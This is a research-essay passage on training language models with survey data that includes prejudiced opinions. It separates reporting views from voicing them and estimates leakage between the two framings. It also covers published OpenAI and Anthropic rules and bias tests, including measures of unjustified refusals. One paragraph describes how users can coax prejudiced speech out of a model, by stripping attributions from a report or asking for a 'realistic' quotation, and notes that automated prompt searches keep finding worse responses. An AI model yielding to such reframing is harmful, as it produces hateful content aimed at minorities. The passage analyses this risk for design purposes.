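Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* why keeping harmful text can help. They trained versions of Olmo-1B with different proportions of toxic data. More toxic data made the base model more toxic, but it also made toxicity easier to isolate in the model's internal activity. After they suppressed toxicity in that activity, the models trained on toxic data had a better balance of low toxicity and general ability. This favours keeping the full survey somewhere in training and separately controlling which views the model expresses, although a prejudiced opinion about neighbours may not be as easy to isolate as abusive language.

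### Separate targets for opinions and reports

Together, these experiments suggest a third design, which trains reports on the full survey and applies the filter or penalty only to first-person answers. For one question, the loss could be

KL(p‖q_report) + KL(p′‖q_own)

where q_report is the distribution the model states when someone asks about the residents, and q_own is the distribution of its own answers. A developer who prefers a penalty can replace the second term with KL(p‖q_own) + λ · H(q_own). Since the two distributions belong to different prompts, a flexible enough model can fit both. Accurate reports then no longer require the model to voice anything.

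For the neighbourhood question, the developer would write two sets of training examples. After "Do you agree?", the target would be 62.5% "strongly disagree" and 37.5% "disagree". After "How did the residents answer?", the target would be a sentence giving the real percentages, 50, 30, 15 and 5. The survey doesn't include reasons for the answers, but the developer could add some from interviews with residents and attribute them. Varying the wording in both sets should make the model less likely to tie either response to one phrase.

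This amounts to Korbak and colleagues' labelled training, with the user's question as the label. It also avoids teaching the model that nobody in the town holds the prejudiced views, because training never presents the filtered survey shares as a fact about the town.

Characters don't fit neatly into either set. If the developer treats them as first-person answers, survey researchers can no longer simulate segregationists. If the developer trains them on the full target, any user can get the prejudiced answers by asking for a character. SubPOP's technique avoids this problem by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small number of added weights. A developer can train separate weights on the full survey for researchers and on the edited survey for the public chat assistant, so that what the model learns from one doesn't affect the other, and load whichever version is appropriate.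 Reports and opinions are hard to separate this way because a user may ask for both in the same conversation.

### Leakage between the two framings

The design's weak point is that one set of weights produces both kinds of answer, so training on one may change the other. Suppose this leakage makes the model respond 10% of the time as if it had received the other kind of prompt. It would then give a prejudiced answer of its own 2% of the time, and the 20% in its reports might shrink to 18%. In a town where 80% want the minority out, it would give a prejudiced answer of its own 8% of the time. To keep that rate under 1%, leakage would have to be below 5% in the original neighbourhood and about 1.3% in the more prejudiced town.

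No experiment seems to have measured this on survey data. The closest evidence is from Wang and colleagues, who tested increasing amounts of toxic text, from 20 million to 320 million tokens. As the amount grew, the masked model became better at recognizing toxicity, but its writing also became slightly more toxic, though the increase was much smaller than under ordinary training. This suggests that reading harmful text can affect what a model writes even when training never rewards the harmful words. The spillover between contexts in Bakman and colleagues' experiments suggests the same.

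Some users will cause leakage deliberately. A user can ask for the residents' reasons and then ask the model to remove every "they believe", or request a realistic quotation from a resident who agrees. Korbak and colleagues used a second model to search for prompts that provoked bad responses, and after ten rounds the search was still finding prompts that provoked worse ones for every training method. Labelled training has an obvious weakness, since the model has learned what follows the bad marker. A model trained with separate framings has learned to describe prejudice in detail, and some users will find ways to turn the description into a prejudiced speech.

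Filtering every kind of prompt would not remove this risk, because the pretrained model can already write a segregationist speech. It would mainly make the reports less accurate. A filter on reports is worth considering only if the information itself is dangerous, and it is hard to argue that opinion poll results are.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

AI companies' published rules also separate describing a view from endorsing it. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, describes how the company's models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) presents the February 2025 version, which OpenAI has since revised, as a commitment to intellectual freedom with guardrails against real harm. The blogger thezvi lists that version's rules in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, including "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" and "Avoid hateful content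 directed at protected groups".

For the neighbourhood question, these two rules are easy to reconcile when the user asks what share agree or why. Libertarian Guide's *AI Should Empower People to Explore, Debate, and Create Without Arbitrary Restrictions* quotes a passage about violent extremism that makes a similar distinction. The passage bars content that praises or endorses extremist agendas and permits factual or critical discussion, for example in news reporting and education. The rules conflict over the segregationist character, since a convincing performance presents a perspective and is also hateful content. Another rule on thezvi's list requires models to comply with requests to transform sensitive content, which could cover a user who wants the attributions removed from a report. The limits of that permission aren't clear from the titles alone.

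Refusing to describe the residents' views could itself count as bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* measures unjustified refusals of political questions, along with responses that omit a perspective where several legitimate ones exist. Someone else must still decide which perspectives are legitimate, just as someone must set the window of reasonableness in Sorensen and colleagues' roadmap. OpenAI is wary of making too many such decisions, and warns in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if models chose which instructions to obey by the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Defining a harmful set requires a moral judgment of this sort for each question. Applying the set only to first-person answers at least prevents it from affecting answers to factual questions about what people think.

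Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests for even-handedness by giving a model pairs of requests from opposing political sides. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of arguing that the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare and then that the law weakens it. The test checks whether the two responses are equally thorough, whether they acknowledge counterarguments, and how often the model refuses. Recent Claude models do well on the test. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

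This approach suits reports about the neighbourhood, where a model should explain the views of residents who want the minority out as carefully as those of residents who don't. It suits advocacy much less well. Few developers would want equally good essays for and against segregation, but a model that refused to write one of them would lose points if the test included that pair. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

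Anthropic also sets a demanding standard for answering "Why do they agree?". According to Fortune (2025), its instructions tell Claude to be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a position so that the people who hold it would recognize it as their own. Models can fail this test by caricature as well as by omission. When Meister and colleagues had models play Democrats rating books, the simulated Democrats said 13% of the time that they were very unlikely to read a book, compared with 33% for real Democrats. A model's account of the segregationist residents could be distorted in the same way, with more hatred and less worry about house prices than they express, or the reverse. The developer couldn't detect such an error from the survey's percentages and would have to compare the account with what the residents say in their own words.
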